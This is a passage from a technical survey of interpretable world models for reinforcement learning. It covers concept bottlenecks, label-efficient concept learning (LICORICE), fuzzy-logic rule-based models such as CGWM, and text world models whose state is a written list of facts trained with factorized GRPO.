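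The results for concept embeddings, which leaked more than a network with no concepts on both MPI3D and CIFAR-10, matter most for CBWM. If Balloch had added the penalty to CBWM, it would have pulled each concept vector towards one of two fixed values and forced details such as an object's position into the residual. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement as future work, with one extra component for whatever the concepts omit. This would at least keep that information in one known place, though the residual would probably have to be much larger.

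### Learning concepts from few labels

The concept loss and the leakage penalty need the true concept values for the training images. CBWM's pre-training demonstrations alone contain at least 540,000 frames, far too many to label by hand.

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*, reduced the number of labels to a few hundred or a few thousand. Their agents have a concept bottleneck in the policy and no transition model, so the results concern the cost of learning concepts, not the accuracy of predictions. LICORICE divides its budget of labels over several rounds. In each round it does the following:

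1. The agent acts with its current policy, and LICORICE keeps each state it visits with a probability of 2% or 10%, depending on the environment. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so this decorrelation makes the pool of candidates more varied. The pool grows to four or ten times the number of labels available for the round.
2. Five separate concept models predict the concepts of every state in the pool, and LICORICE requests labels for the states where they disagree most. For a concept with distinct categories, the disagreement is 1 minus the share of votes for the most popular answer. If three models predict an open door and two a closed one, it is 0.4. For a continuous concept, it is the variance of the five predictions.
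3. The concept part of the policy trains on all the labels collected so far. LICORICE then freezes it and trains the part that chooses actions by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The rounds matter because a better policy reaches new states. An untrained agent seldom gets through a locked door, so labels collected only at the start would include few examples of what lies beyond it. Freezing prevents the reward from reshaping the concepts, which can happen when everything trains together. The action part receives only the most likely category of each discrete concept, so small differences in probability can't carry extra information the way they can in a standard bottleneck.

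Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on five environments with image input. PixelCartPole requires balancing a pole on a cart, DoorKey is a small grid with a key and a locked door, and DynamicObstacles is a grid with moving obstacles. Boxing and Pong are Atari games. Reward is given as a share of what an agent achieved when it received the true concepts:

| Environment | Labels | Reward | Concept error | Reward with GPT-4o's labels | Concept error with GPT-4o's labels |
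|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 100% | 0.02 (squared error) | 6% | 0.25 (squared error) |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 5% | 83% | 31% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 0% | 88% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 22% | 98% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 13% | 71% |

An earlier method with unlimited labels did about as well but used between 1 million and 15 million of them. Its main advantage was in Pong, where its concept error was close to zero. Each label covers all the concepts of a state, so 300 labels in DoorKey, which has 12 concepts, amount to 3,600 values. Ye and colleagues simulated a perfect human annotator by taking these values from the environments' code or the games' memory, but real annotators would make mistakes.

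The choice of which states to label made a large difference. In DoorKey, an agent that used all 300 labels on the first states it met reached 46% of the possible reward, with a concept error of 46%. Labelling states at random points in training raised the reward to 89% and lowered the concept error to 27%. When Ye and colleagues removed decorrelation from LICORICE, its reward in DoorKey fell to 78%, and when they removed selection by disagreement, it fell to 82%. Using a single round hardly affected the reward in DoorKey but cut it to 53% in PixelCartPole.

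The results for Pong show that a high reward is weak evidence that an agent's concepts are correct. With 1,000 labels, the agent reached 99% of the possible reward, although 65% of its concept values were wrong. This may be partly because the concepts in Pong have from 88 to 704 possible values, and a value that is slightly off counts as an error. An agent can probably play well if it knows roughly where the ball is. Ye and colleagues increased the number of labels to 5,000 to reduce the concept error rather than to improve the agent's play.

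For the last two columns of the table, the labels came from GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. In the two grids, the agent's concept error was about the same as GPT-4o's, so the agent learned GPT-4o's mistakes along with the concepts. In DoorKey, GPT-4o was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open. It also did badly on speeds, which it had to work out from several frames, and on exact positions in the Atari games. More labels didn't always help. In Boxing, the reward fell from 34% with 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels to 22% with 3,000. Vision-language models have improved greatly since then, so these error rates are a poor guide to how well current ones would do.

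LICORICE would need changes to work for a transition model. It labels states that its current policy visits, but a transition model also has to predict what follows from bad actions. The model must learn from consecutive states too, while decorrelation picks states that are far apart in time. A concept detector trained on these scattered labels could label the frames between them, but its mistakes would appear in the transition data as changes that never happened.

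A shorter list of concepts would also reduce labelling work. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* uses state abstraction theory, which describes when an agent can treat different states as the same, to bound how well an agent can perform with a chosen subset of concepts.

### Concepts learned without labels for their values

Some systems learn concepts without labelled values, but people still have to name the concepts at some point. In an early example, *Learning Concept-Based Causal Transition and Symbolic Reasoning for Visual Planning*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2023) chose the names before training. Their system plans how to move household objects around a simulated workbench. It has six slots, one each for an object's type, horizontal position, vertical position, rotation, colour and size.

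The system learns from pairs of images that differ in exactly one of these properties, together with a number that identifies the property. For a yellow pot and a green pot, the number identifies colour as the difference but doesn't specify the two colours. An encoder turns each image into six vectors, called tokens. The system then replaces the yellow pot's colour token with the green pot's, and a decoder has to produce the image of the green pot. This substitution gives the method its name, the Substitution-based Concept Learner. A further loss penalises the model unless the colour token differs more between the two images than any other token.

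This is weak supervision, and it requires close control over the environment because real photographs seldom come in pairs that differ in only one respect. Qian and colleagues generated 234,400 images covering every combination of values and used 40% of the combinations for training.

After training, a clustering algorithm groups the tokens in each slot into as many clusters as the property has values. A colour cluster has a number, and a person has to look at some examples to find out that it means green. The system counts how often each action leads from one cluster to another, and it plans with these counts. A separate neural transition model predicts the next tokens from the current ones and the action:

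C′ₜ₊₁ = T(Cₜ, aₜ)

A decoder combines the predicted tokens with an encoding of the background to produce the next image. The object's dynamics therefore pass through named slots, as a concept bottleneck transition model requires, although the slots hold vectors, which could leak information beyond the named concepts.

The planner's most likely plan was correct 97.9% of the time on the easiest tasks, which involve only moving an object, and 55.1% of the time on the hardest, which include obstacles, colour changes and rotations. When Qian and colleagues replaced their concept learner with either of two alternatives that had no information about which property differed, accuracy on the easiest tasks fell to 54.1% with one and 0.5% with the other. The alternatives also differ from their learner in other ways, but the gap suggests that the weak labels helped considerably.

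*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses no concept labels. Its method trains teams of agents for games such as StarCraft combat scenarios, where each agent sees only part of the battlefield. Each agent has 8, 16 or 24 concept slots, built like the concept embedding layer in CBWM. A slot's probability has no label to match, so it has no agreed meaning at the start. The agent estimates the value of its actions from these concepts.

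A forward model, which is a small transition model over the concept vectors, predicts the next ones from the current ones and the agent's action:

ĉₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ), with loss ‖ĉₜ₊₁ − cₜ₊₁‖²

This loss would be zero if the concept vectors never changed. Two other losses discourage this. One requires a decoder to rebuild the agent's observation from its concepts, and the other requires a second decoder to rebuild the full game state from a summary of all the agents' concepts. None of these losses directly penalises two slots for encoding the same thing.

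The agents receive the forward model's prediction error as an extra reward, which encourages them to explore situations where the concepts change in unexpected ways. They don't plan with the model or practise inside it. The actual next concepts come from a recurrent network that reads the new observation. When Sun and colleagues removed the extra reward, performance dropped sharply on one of the hardest maps, where the full method won more than 90% of its games. This shows that prediction error measured in concepts can help exploration, but not that the forward model would stay accurate over a rollout.

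Sun and colleagues name the concepts after training. They vary each concept slightly and measure how much this changes the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the state of a particular enemy. An algorithm then matches each part to a different concept so that the concepts have the largest total influence on their matched parts. The names come from the game's designers, who had already divided the observation into labelled parts. An agent that saw only pixels would have no labelled parts to take names from. The matches can also change between training runs.

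Forcing each part to have its own concept can make the concepts look more distinct than they are. Suppose concept A has an influence of 0.9 on enemy 1 and 0.8 on enemy 2, while concept B has 0.8 on enemy 1 and 0.1 on enemy 2. The match with the highest total influence, 1.6, assigns enemy 2 to A and enemy 1 to B. A is then named "enemy 2" although it affects enemy 1 more, and the names hide that both concepts strongly affect enemy 1.

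An agent can also rely much more on a few of its learned concepts than on the rest. *Prism* (2026) tested this in a Go-playing agent with a concept bottleneck in its policy. The agent won all its games against the program GnuGo. One concept was active in 15.4% of positions, and replacing the agent's moves in those positions with random ones reduced its win rate to 51.8%. The same test reduced the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for three other concepts, and by less than 5 points for each of the remaining 60 tested.

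## Named concepts with transition rules written by people

The models described so far learn their transitions, so training can favour packing extra information into a concept. In Andreoni and colleagues' Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM), people write the transition rules, which contain no adjustable numbers, and only the encoder learns. The encoder's outputs are the whole state, so no residual or memory vector can carry information outside the concepts. Encoding the agent's position in the difference between concept values of 0.93 and 0.97 would not help either, because no later part of the model can learn to decode it.

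They tested the design on two games. In Ice Slider, an agent on an 8-by-8 grid slides in its chosen direction until a rock or the edge stops it, and it has to come to rest on the goal. Two Rooms is a 9-by-15 grid with a wall down the middle. Its door opens one step after the agent stands on a button, and stepping on lava ends the episode.

The encoder gives each kind of object a truth value between 0 and 1 in every cell, for a total of 192 values in Ice Slider and 810 in Two Rooms. It computes a cell's values only from the 8-by-8 block of pixels that shows that cell. The design therefore fixes each concept's location in advance, so the encoder only has to learn what the objects look like.

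### A rule worked by hand

Andreoni and colleagues use fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. In ordinary logic, a rule is either satisfied or broken, and a small change in the encoder's output usually doesn't change which, so a network has little to learn from. In the version of fuzzy logic they train with, called log-product, "a and b" has the value ab, "a or b" has the value a + b − ab, and "not a" has the value 1 − a.

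The movement rule in Two Rooms puts the agent in a cell at the next step if it moved there from the neighbouring cell and met no wall or closed door, or if it was already there and walked into an obstacle. Suppose the agent moves right from cell (1,2), and the encoder gives "agent in (1,2)" a truth value of 0.9. For cell (1,3), it gives "wall" 0.1, "closed door" 0.2 and "agent" 0.

1. The value of "obstacle in (1,3)" is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28.
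2. The value of "no obstacle in (1,3)" is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.
3. The action has the value 1, so "agent in (1,3)" at the next step is 0.9 × 1 × 0.72 = 0.648. The second case adds nothing, since the agent was not in (1,3) before.

If the next image clearly shows the agent in (1,3), the cross-entropy error is −log 0.648 = 0.434. Training can reduce this error by raising the probability the encoder assigns to the agent being in (1,2) and lowering the probability it assigns to a wall or door being in (1,3).

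Uncertainty also accumulates over a rollout. After ten such moves, the correct cell would have a value of 0.9 × 0.72¹⁰, or about 0.03. Long rollouts therefore need truth values close to 0 or 1.

Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "next", "always" and "eventually". "Eventually" works like "or" across all the steps. If "agent at goal" has the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in three images, then "the agent eventually reaches the goal" has the value 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928.

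### Learning from whole-trajectory labels

Each trajectory in Two Rooms has three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. Ice Slider has only the first. No label gives the location of any object. The training data also include the actions, and four losses train the encoder:

1. The specification loss compares each label with the truth value of the matching statement, such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal".
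2. The constraint loss penalises violations of facts that hold in every trajectory. For example, there is exactly one agent, and it never occupies a wall cell.
3. The prediction loss compares the state that the rules predict with the state that the encoder reads from the next image.
4. The entropy loss pushes truth values towards 0.5, which keeps the encoder from committing too early. Its weight falls from 1.5 to zero over the first half of training.

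None of these would be enough alone. For example, an encoder that output 0 for everything would have zero prediction loss, because the rules keep an empty grid empty, but it would violate the constraint that there is exactly one agent.

The rules make it possible to locate objects from such sparse labels. If the agent reached the goal, one constraint requires the agent and the goal to share a cell in the last image. If the last action was a step right, another constraint puts the agent one cell to the left in the previous image. Fifty trajectories of Two Rooms have only 150 labels, far fewer than the 3,600 concept values that LICORICE used in DoorKey, but people have to write the rules first.

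Constraints of the form "if A, then B" can teach the encoder the wrong lesson. One of them is:

agent in g and action "right" and at the goal next → goal in the cell to the right of g

Suppose a rule's antecedent (the "if" part) has the value 0.8 and its consequent has the value 0.1. If the rule means "not A, or B", its value is 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Training can raise this value by increasing the consequent, as intended, or by decreasing the antecedent, for example by making the encoder miss an agent that it had correctly detected. Decreasing the antecedent is slightly more effective here, because a small decrease raises the rule's value by 0.9 times that amount, compared with 0.8 times for the same increase in the consequent.

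Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the gradients into the antecedent's concepts. The model still uses the values of these concepts to evaluate the rule, but the rule changes only how the encoder detects the goal. The encoder learns the agent's position from other constraints, which have the position as their consequent.

Both the blocking and the entropy loss were necessary. With 3,200 trajectories of Two Rooms, the full method had a perfect F1 score of 1.00. The score fell to 0.25 without the blocking and to 0.63 without the entropy loss. F1 combines false detections and misses into one number, so an encoder that never detected the agent would score 0, even if it got every empty cell right.

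In Ice Slider with 3,200 trajectories, seven of the ten runs without the entropy loss succeeded. The constraint losses came down only in those seven, so someone could probably recognise a failed run without concept labels.

### Planning through the rules

The rules also let the agent plan without a learned policy:

1. The encoder reads the first image.
2. The planner creates 128 random plans, each with a score for every action at every step, and converts the scores into truth values.
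3. The rules roll each plan forward and give a truth value for "the agent eventually reaches the goal".
4. The planner follows the gradient of that value back through the rules to adjust the scores, and repeats this 300 times.

The agent then carries out a plan without looking at the environment again.

A different fuzzy logic works better for this purpose. Gödel logic uses the minimum value for "and" and the maximum for "or". In the example above, it gives "agent in (1,3)" the value min(0.9, 1, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8. This result depends only on the door's value, so only the door receives a gradient. Such sparse gradients probably explain why Gödel logic failed to ground the concepts in training, regardless of the number of trajectories.

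In planning, however, Gödel logic is useful because a formula made of minimums, maximums and "1 − x" has a value above 1/2 exactly when it is true after rounding every input to 0 or 1, provided no input is exactly 1/2. Log-product lacks this property. Two conditions with values of 0.6 both round to true, but their product, 0.36, rounds to false.

The planner takes advantage of this with the Gödel Trick. It adds random noise to the scores, subtracts the midpoint of the two highest from each, and squeezes the results into the range from 0 to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 0.62, 0.38, 0.18 and 0.08. Exactly one action is above 1/2, so if the goal's value is also above 1/2, a plan made of the actions above 1/2 reaches the goal according to the rules. The noise lets the planner try different actions instead of settling on the first promising plan. Because the encoder and planner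 use the same rules, the encoder can train with log-product and the planner can use Gödel logic without retraining.

### Grounding over long rollouts

Andreoni and colleagues compared CGWM with two other models. They trained all three on 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 trajectories, with ten random seeds for each.

LeWorldModel is a neural world model that predicts an encoding of the next image instead of the image itself. It has no named concepts, so a linear probe trained on the true concept values extracted the concept values from its latent state. The original version used a single latent vector for the whole grid and lost track of the agent and door by the tenth imagined step, so Andreoni and colleagues gave it a separate vector for each cell.

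The other comparison was NeSy-MM, a model from *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) that combines neural perception with logical transition rules. It samples definite states from the encoder's probabilities and applies the rules to each, instead of passing fuzzy values through the rules. It received the same rules, constraints and labels as CGWM.

The table gives the F1 for the two concepts that change during an episode of Two Rooms, the agent and the door:

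| Model | Training trajectories | First image | 10 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead | 40 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LeWorldModel | 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| LeWorldModel | 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| NeSy-MM | 3,200 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

In Ice Slider, CGWM scored 1.00 throughout, even with 50 trajectories. After 20 steps, LeWorldModel scored 0.95 with 3,200 trajectories and 0.37 with 50.

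CGWM's perfect rollouts are unsurprising, because the environment follows exactly the rules that people gave the model. Once the encoder reads the first image correctly, the predictions can't drift. The experiment was needed to show that a few labels per trajectory were enough to teach the encoder every concept (third column). That perceptual task was fairly easy, though, since the encoder had to recognise only six kinds of object, each in its own block of pixels.

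NeSy-MM's scores show that correct rules don't guarantee good grounding. But it was tested on a harder problem than the one De Smet and colleagues designed it for. In their image experiment, it had to find only the agent, and training used the agent's final position directly.

That earlier experiment also shows why image error is a poor test of a transition model. De Smet and colleagues generated image sequences of an agent moving on a 10-by-10 grid. A transformer had a lower pixel error than NeSy-MM, but its images matched the agent's true path only 30.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% for NeSy-MM. An agent covers few pixels, so drawing it in the wrong cell adds little to the pixel error. When they replaced NeSy-MM's rules with a neural transition, its match rate fell to 1.5%.

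### Planning success

Andreoni and colleagues then tested planning on 100 starting positions per seed:

| Test | CGWM with Gödel Trick | CGWM with log-product | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms, fixed wall, no lava | 100% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms, door opens and closes repeatedly | 94.9% | 84.3% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 actions | 100% | 99.8% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, shortest possible plan | 100% | 90.4% | 3.6% |

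In the last row, the agent has no spare actions, so a single mistake means failure. On the hard version of Two Rooms, where the layout changes in every episode, CGWM with the Gödel Trick solved 96.3% of cases. With 18 lava cells instead of the 6 in training, it solved 88.4%. It failed mostly in cases that needed long plans, which suggests that the failures came from the search for a plan, not the encoder.

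LeWorldModel had several advantages. It trained for four times as many steps and received a new image after every five actions and a reward for pressing the button. But it had to learn the dynamics, while CGWM started with complete rules for them. The comparison is especially uneven for the door that opens and closes repeatedly, because people replaced CGWM's transition rules with the correct new ones but gave LeWorldModel no information about the change. The result shows that a rule-based model is easy to update once somebody knows what has changed, but not that CGWM would still work after a change nobody had noticed.

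### Where the assumptions matter

The method depends on complete and correct rules, deterministic dynamics, and concepts that are all visible in a single image. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and their experiments don't test what happens when a rule is wrong or missing.

A wrong rule would probably damage perception as well as prediction. If pressing the button opened the door immediately under the rules but one step later in the environment, the prediction loss would penalise a correct encoder at every press.

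A missing rule can cause a reasoning shortcut, where the encoder satisfies all the rules and labels with the wrong concepts. For example, suppose the rules said only that reaching the goal or stepping on lava ends the episode, and the labels recorded only whether it had ended that way. An encoder could then swap "goal" and "lava" without penalty. It would still predict the end of the episode correctly, but a plan to reach the goal would lead the agent to lava.

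Random events cause a different problem, because truth values don't combine like probabilities. Suppose an enemy moves left or right with equal probability. If "enemy on the left" and "enemy on the right" each have a value of 0.5, log-product gives "left or right" a value of 0.75, although the enemy is certain to be on one side or the other. NeSy-MM avoids this by sampling definite states.

The repeatedly opening door also makes a single image insufficient. A closed door might stay closed until someone presses the button, or it might be about to open again. The six concepts don't distinguish these cases, so the new rule also uses the door's state one step earlier.

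### Learning part of the transition

Several systems require less knowledge from people. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, WorldCloner, which learns its rules. Physically Interpretable World Models (PIWM) start from equations with unknown parameters. NeSy-MM can also use a neural network for the part of a transition that nobody knows.

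| System | Input | What people supply | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGWM | Images | All the rules, labels for whole trajectories | How to detect concepts |
| NeSy-MM, enemy test | Starting positions and actions | The rules of the game, labels for hits and deaths | How enemies move |
| WorldCloner | Symbolic features | Names and values of the features | All the rules |
| PIWM | Images | The form of the equations, intervals for physical quantities | How to detect the quantities, and constants such as mass |

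De Smet and colleagues tested NeSy-MM on predicting whether enemies would kill an agent. The model was given the rules of movement and damage but not how the enemies behaved. All models were trained on ten-step games with one enemy on a 10-by-10 grid. On similar games, a transformer had a balanced accuracy of 75.7% and NeSy-MM had 64.5%. (Balanced accuracy gives deaths and survivals equal weight, so guessing scores about 50%.) On 20-step games with two enemies and a 15-by-15 grid, NeSy-MM reached 77.1% and the transformer 41.5%. The given rules seem to have helped the learned part transfer to larger games but reduced accuracy on familiar ones.

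WorldCloner starts with no rules. Each rule it learns consists of a range of states, an action and an effect. Suppose that steps to the right succeed from columns 2 and 6 of a row. WorldCloner extends one rule to cover columns 2 to 6, including the columns it hasn't tried. If a step from column 4 later fails because there is a box in column 5, WorldCloner splits the range into columns 2 to 3 and 5 to 6, and adds a rule for column 4 with no effect. When no existing rule can fit an observation, WorldCloner creates one for that exact state.

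In an empty grid, WorldCloner learned to predict the next state almost perfectly after only about 2,000 steps. However, it received the position, type and colour of every object, what the agent was carrying, and whether each door was locked, so it never had to detect concepts in images.

Balloch and colleagues also changed the environment after training, for example so that a different key opened the door. WorldCloner could correct a rule after a single failed attempt, but it still had to find the key that worked. Its neural policy adapted much more slowly than its rules, even though 40% of its practice took place inside the updated model. It needed about 980,000 real steps to recover, compared with 530,000 for DreamerV2 (the version before the Dreamer described earlier) and 2.25 million for a model-free agent.

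When lava became safe to cross, WorldCloner adapted in 83,000 steps and DreamerV2 never did. DreamerV2's world model kept predicting that lava was harmful, so its policy avoided the lava and never collected the data that would have corrected the model. These results are averages over only three runs.

Rules over grid cells don't suit a moving car or a falling pole, because the relevant concepts are continuous quantities such as position and speed. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) argues that the latent states in world models of such systems should have explicit physical meaning.

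PIWM gives part of the latent state a physical meaning and leaves another part, much like a residual, free for visual detail. Its labels are intervals instead of exact values. Suppose a position ranges over 10 metres and each interval covers 10% of that range. An object at 4.0 metres might then have the label "between 3.8 and 4.8". The midpoint is off by 0.3 metres, but such errors can average out over many images.

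People know the form of the transition equation. From two successive positions, such as 1.0 and 1.2 metres, the model can calculate the speed and predict that the next position will be 1.4 metres if no force acts. If a motor pushes the object, the change in speed also depends on the object's mass, which the model learns by comparing its predictions with later labels.

In tests on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and driving a small car, PIWM made smaller errors over 30-step rollouts than purely neural sequence models. Its estimates of the physical constants were also close to the true values in the first two tasks, while the car's true constants were unknown. But it used 60,000 trajectories per task, with an interval label at every step. The intervals were made by adding noise to known true values. CGWM needed far fewer labels because its rules were complete.

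Incomplete equations can also cause PIWM to learn parameters that do not match the physical quantities they are named after. If an equation omits air resistance, training may partly compensate by making the mass too large. The predictions could then be accurate under familiar conditions even though the learned mass is wrong.

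## World models whose state is a written list of facts

CGWM needs complete rules and PIWM needs equations, so both depend on people who already understand the environment. A pretrained language model has learned a good deal about everyday objects, such as keys and doors, from ordinary text. Gao and colleagues use one as a world model and make its latent state a list of short written facts. Their environments are text adventure games, where observations are already in words, so the model doesn't have to detect concepts in images.

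*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, uses the term "text world model" for any transition function that returns the next state as text. The state can be free prose, structured data or program code. The lists in this section are structured data, in which each fact has a predicate and its arguments, as in open(door).

### One model, three prompts

Suppose the agent in the grid has picked up the key and walked to the closed door, and its next action is "open door". The model handles this in three steps:

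1. Encoding: the model reads the whole history and writes the current state: at(agent, doorway), in(key, inventory), closed(door).
2. Transition: a second prompt contains only this list and the action. The model writes the next state: at(agent, doorway), in(key, inventory), open(door).
3. Decoding: a third prompt contains only the new list and the action. The model writes the observation, for example "You unlock the door and it opens."

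The same network, with the same weights, performs all three steps. Because the history appears only in the first prompt, the design satisfies strict mediation. A rollout repeats the second step, so if the next action were "go east", the model would apply it to the list in which the door is open. If the encoder had left out the key, the second prompt would not mention it, and the model could not reliably predict whether the door opens.

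Here the dynamics themselves run on the readable state, which was doubtful in CBWM, and there is no residual beside it.

### What accurate prediction implies about the state

Gao and colleagues call a state sufficient if it predicts the next observation as well as the full history does, for every action:

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = p(oₜ₊₁ | ŝₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history, ŝₜ the written state, aₜ the action and oₜ₊₁ the next observation.

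The first proposition is that under strict mediation, perfect prediction implies a sufficient state. Suppose two histories both end at the closed door, one with the key and one without. If the encoder writes the same list for both, the later steps receive the same input and must make the same prediction for "open door". The door opens in only one case, so the prediction will be wrong in the other. A model that predicts perfectly must therefore write different lists whenever two histories differ in a way that affects the next observation.

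The proof has a gap when the encoder chooses its list at random. Suppose the door sticks and opens with probability 0.8 after history A and 0.2 after history B. The encoder has two lists, X and Y. It writes X 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B, and otherwise writes Y. The model predicts with certainty that the door opens given X and stays shut given Y. Averaged over the encoder's choices, these predictions exactly match the true probabilities for both histories. But X is not sufficient, because the true probability that the door opens given X still depends on the history.

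The proposition therefore needs the prediction from each list to be right, not just the average prediction. Another result in the same paper shows that the predictive information missing from the state can't exceed the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the prediction from each sampled list. If this divergence is small, the state is nearly sufficient. In the example the divergence is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to events that happen.

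Sufficiency also covers only the next observation. When the agent is in a far corner of the left-hand room, no single action reveals whether the door is open, so a sufficient list can omit the door. Gao and colleagues point out that if the transition is also accurate, the list is sufficient over many steps. But no transition can carry forward a fact that the first list left out. A sufficient list can also be false, because a model that always swapped "open" and "closed" could decode its lists just as well.

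The second proposition concerns models that write a state but also keep access to the history. Such a model can write the same meaningless word every time and still predict perfectly from the history, so its predictions can't be used to judge the quality of its state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a world model that predicts from the history with no separate state.

### Why errors need not stay small

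The third proposition compares training with rollouts. A strictly mediated model receives a state and an action in both. A model with access to the history trains on real observations, but in a rollout it receives its own predicted observations, which may contain mistakes.

Strict mediation also changes how errors accumulate. Let Zₘ be the distance between the predicted state and the correct one after m steps, and let η be the error that the transition adds in one step from a correct state. L is the transition's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two states. Then

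Zₘ₊₁ ≤ L·Zₘ + η

If L is below 1, the transition is a contraction, so old errors shrink at every step and the total levels off at no more than η/(1 − L). With η = 0.05 and no initial error, the bound after nine steps is 0.22 for L = 0.8, 0.45 for L = 1 and 1.04 for L = 1.2. With more steps, the bound for L = 0.8 approaches 0.25, while the other two grow without limit. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved a bound of this form for transition models in general in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

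Gao and colleagues stress that strict mediation doesn't guarantee an L below 1, because L depends on what the model learns. For a list of facts, L seems unlikely to be below 1. If two lists differ only in whether the door is open and the agent looks around, a correct transition copies the door's status in both cases, so the lists remain as far apart as before. Any transition that reliably preserves this fact therefore has an L of at least 1. Movement can make L larger still, and Asadi and colleagues calculate a constant of 2 for a simple grid where a wall can block a move from one cell but not from the cell beside it.

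A smaller technical problem is that Gao and colleagues' argument relies on the triangle inequality, which the distance they suggest between lists, 1 minus F1, can violate. For example, a list with only fact a and a list with only fact b are at distance 1, but each is at distance 1/3 from the list with both.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested what happens when the state contains a false fact. In CEO-Bench, a company simulation in which each step is a week, they inserted an invented loss of $5,000 a week into the encoded state and rolled the state forward one step at a time. The false fact lowered accuracy by 8.0 points at one week and 12.0 at ten, on a scale where 100 is perfect, with no steady trend in between. The error persisted without exploding, whereas under a contraction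 it would have faded.

### Training with a tree of samples

Dreamer can adjust its encoder by passing gradients back from a bad prediction. This doesn't work through written text, because words are discrete choices. Gao and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, starting from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

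In ordinary GRPO, all three steps would be parts of one long answer, and the history would stay in view throughout. The new version, factorized GRPO, gives each step its own prompt and builds a tree:

1. From one history, the model samples four current states.
2. From each of these, it samples four next states, 16 in all.
3. From each next state, it samples four observations, 64 in all.

Each observation receives a reward, and each state receives the average reward of the branches below it. Training compares only samples that came from the same prompt. Suppose the encoder writes two lists from one prompt, and the list that mentions a key has an average reward of 0.8, while the list that omits it has 0.4. The group average is 0.6, so training makes the first list more likely and the second less likely, although nobody labelled either. Next states predicted from the second list are compared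 only with each other, so the transition model isn't penalized for the encoder's omission.

With four samples at each stage, one training example gives 21 such groups. Training a 4-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps took 90 GPU-hours, compared with 57 for ordinary GRPO and 5 for supervised training of a model without a state.

### The rewards

The main reward is observation F1. A rule-based parser extracts facts from the predicted and real observations, and F1 measures how well the two sets match. None of the rewards uses the simulator's hidden state.

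Both lists in a branch then go through a format check. Each fact must have exactly one predicate and a list of arguments, the arguments must be short (at most three words in the cooking games), and no fact may appear twice. If either list fails, the branch gets only half its observation reward. If both pass, it gets the full observation reward plus three smaller rewards, each with a weight of 0.1.

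The support reward is the share of facts in the predicted observation that also appear in the next state, plus the improvement in that share over the current state. Suppose the predicted observation says that the agent is in the doorway and the door is open. If the next state contains both facts and the current state contains only the first, the reward is 1 + (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. Extra facts in the next state don't lower this reward, so the state can include facts that will matter later. Because the reward uses the predicted observation instead of the real one, it encourages consistency, and the main reward has to encourage correctness.

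The deduplication reward discourages redundant and contradictory facts. A separate language model checks each pair of facts for implication or contradiction, and the reward is 1 minus the share of pairs that have either. A list of four facts has six pairs, so if the only such pair is "door open" and "door closed", the reward is 5/6.

The ablation reward discourages useless facts. Gao and colleagues compute it by deleting each fact from the next state in turn and decoding the observation again. A fact counts as necessary if removing it lowers observation F1 by more than 0.05, and the reward is the share of facts that are necessary. A fact can look useless now but matter ten steps later, as the door does while the agent is busy elsewhere, so they add this reward only late in training.

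They tested the rewards by adding them one at a time, using the 4-billion-parameter model on cooking games. The last column divides the number of words in the history by the number in the state, so a higher value means a shorter list:

| Rewards | Observation F1, 1 step | Observation F1, 5 steps | Observation F1, 9 steps | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0.733 | 0.494 | 0.408 | – |
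| + format | 0.685 | 0.468 | 0.345 | 47.8 |
| + support | 0.730 | 0.597 | 0.541 | 24.3 |
| + deduplication | 0.729 | 0.607 | 0.562 | 46.2 |
| + ablation | 0.729 | 0.608 | 0.570 | 58.2 |

With only the observation reward (first row), most states were invalid, yet one-step predictions were as good as in any other row. The text evidently carried the necessary information in some form other than a proper list of facts, so strict mediation makes the state informative but not necessarily readable.

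Requiring the format reduced accuracy at every horizon. The support reward restored accuracy at one step and raised it far above its original level at nine steps, while the lists became about twice as long. The last two rewards mainly shortened the lists again. They changed accuracy by less than the standard errors, which are about 0.03.

### Results on TextWorld and ScienceWorld

Gao and colleagues tested the design in two environments. In TextWorld's cooking games, a player explores up to 12 rooms, collects ingredients and prepares a meal. ScienceWorld has 30 kinds of elementary science tasks, such as melting a substance or growing a plant. The data are 2,726 recorded games from TextWorld and 600 from ScienceWorld. Some players were experts, and others acted partly or wholly at random.

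The comparison covered four designs: one with no state, a "leaky" one that writes a state but can still read the history, and two with strict mediation. The state in one strict design is a fixed number of unnamed vectors, trained with an objective like Dreamer's. In the other, it is the written list of facts.

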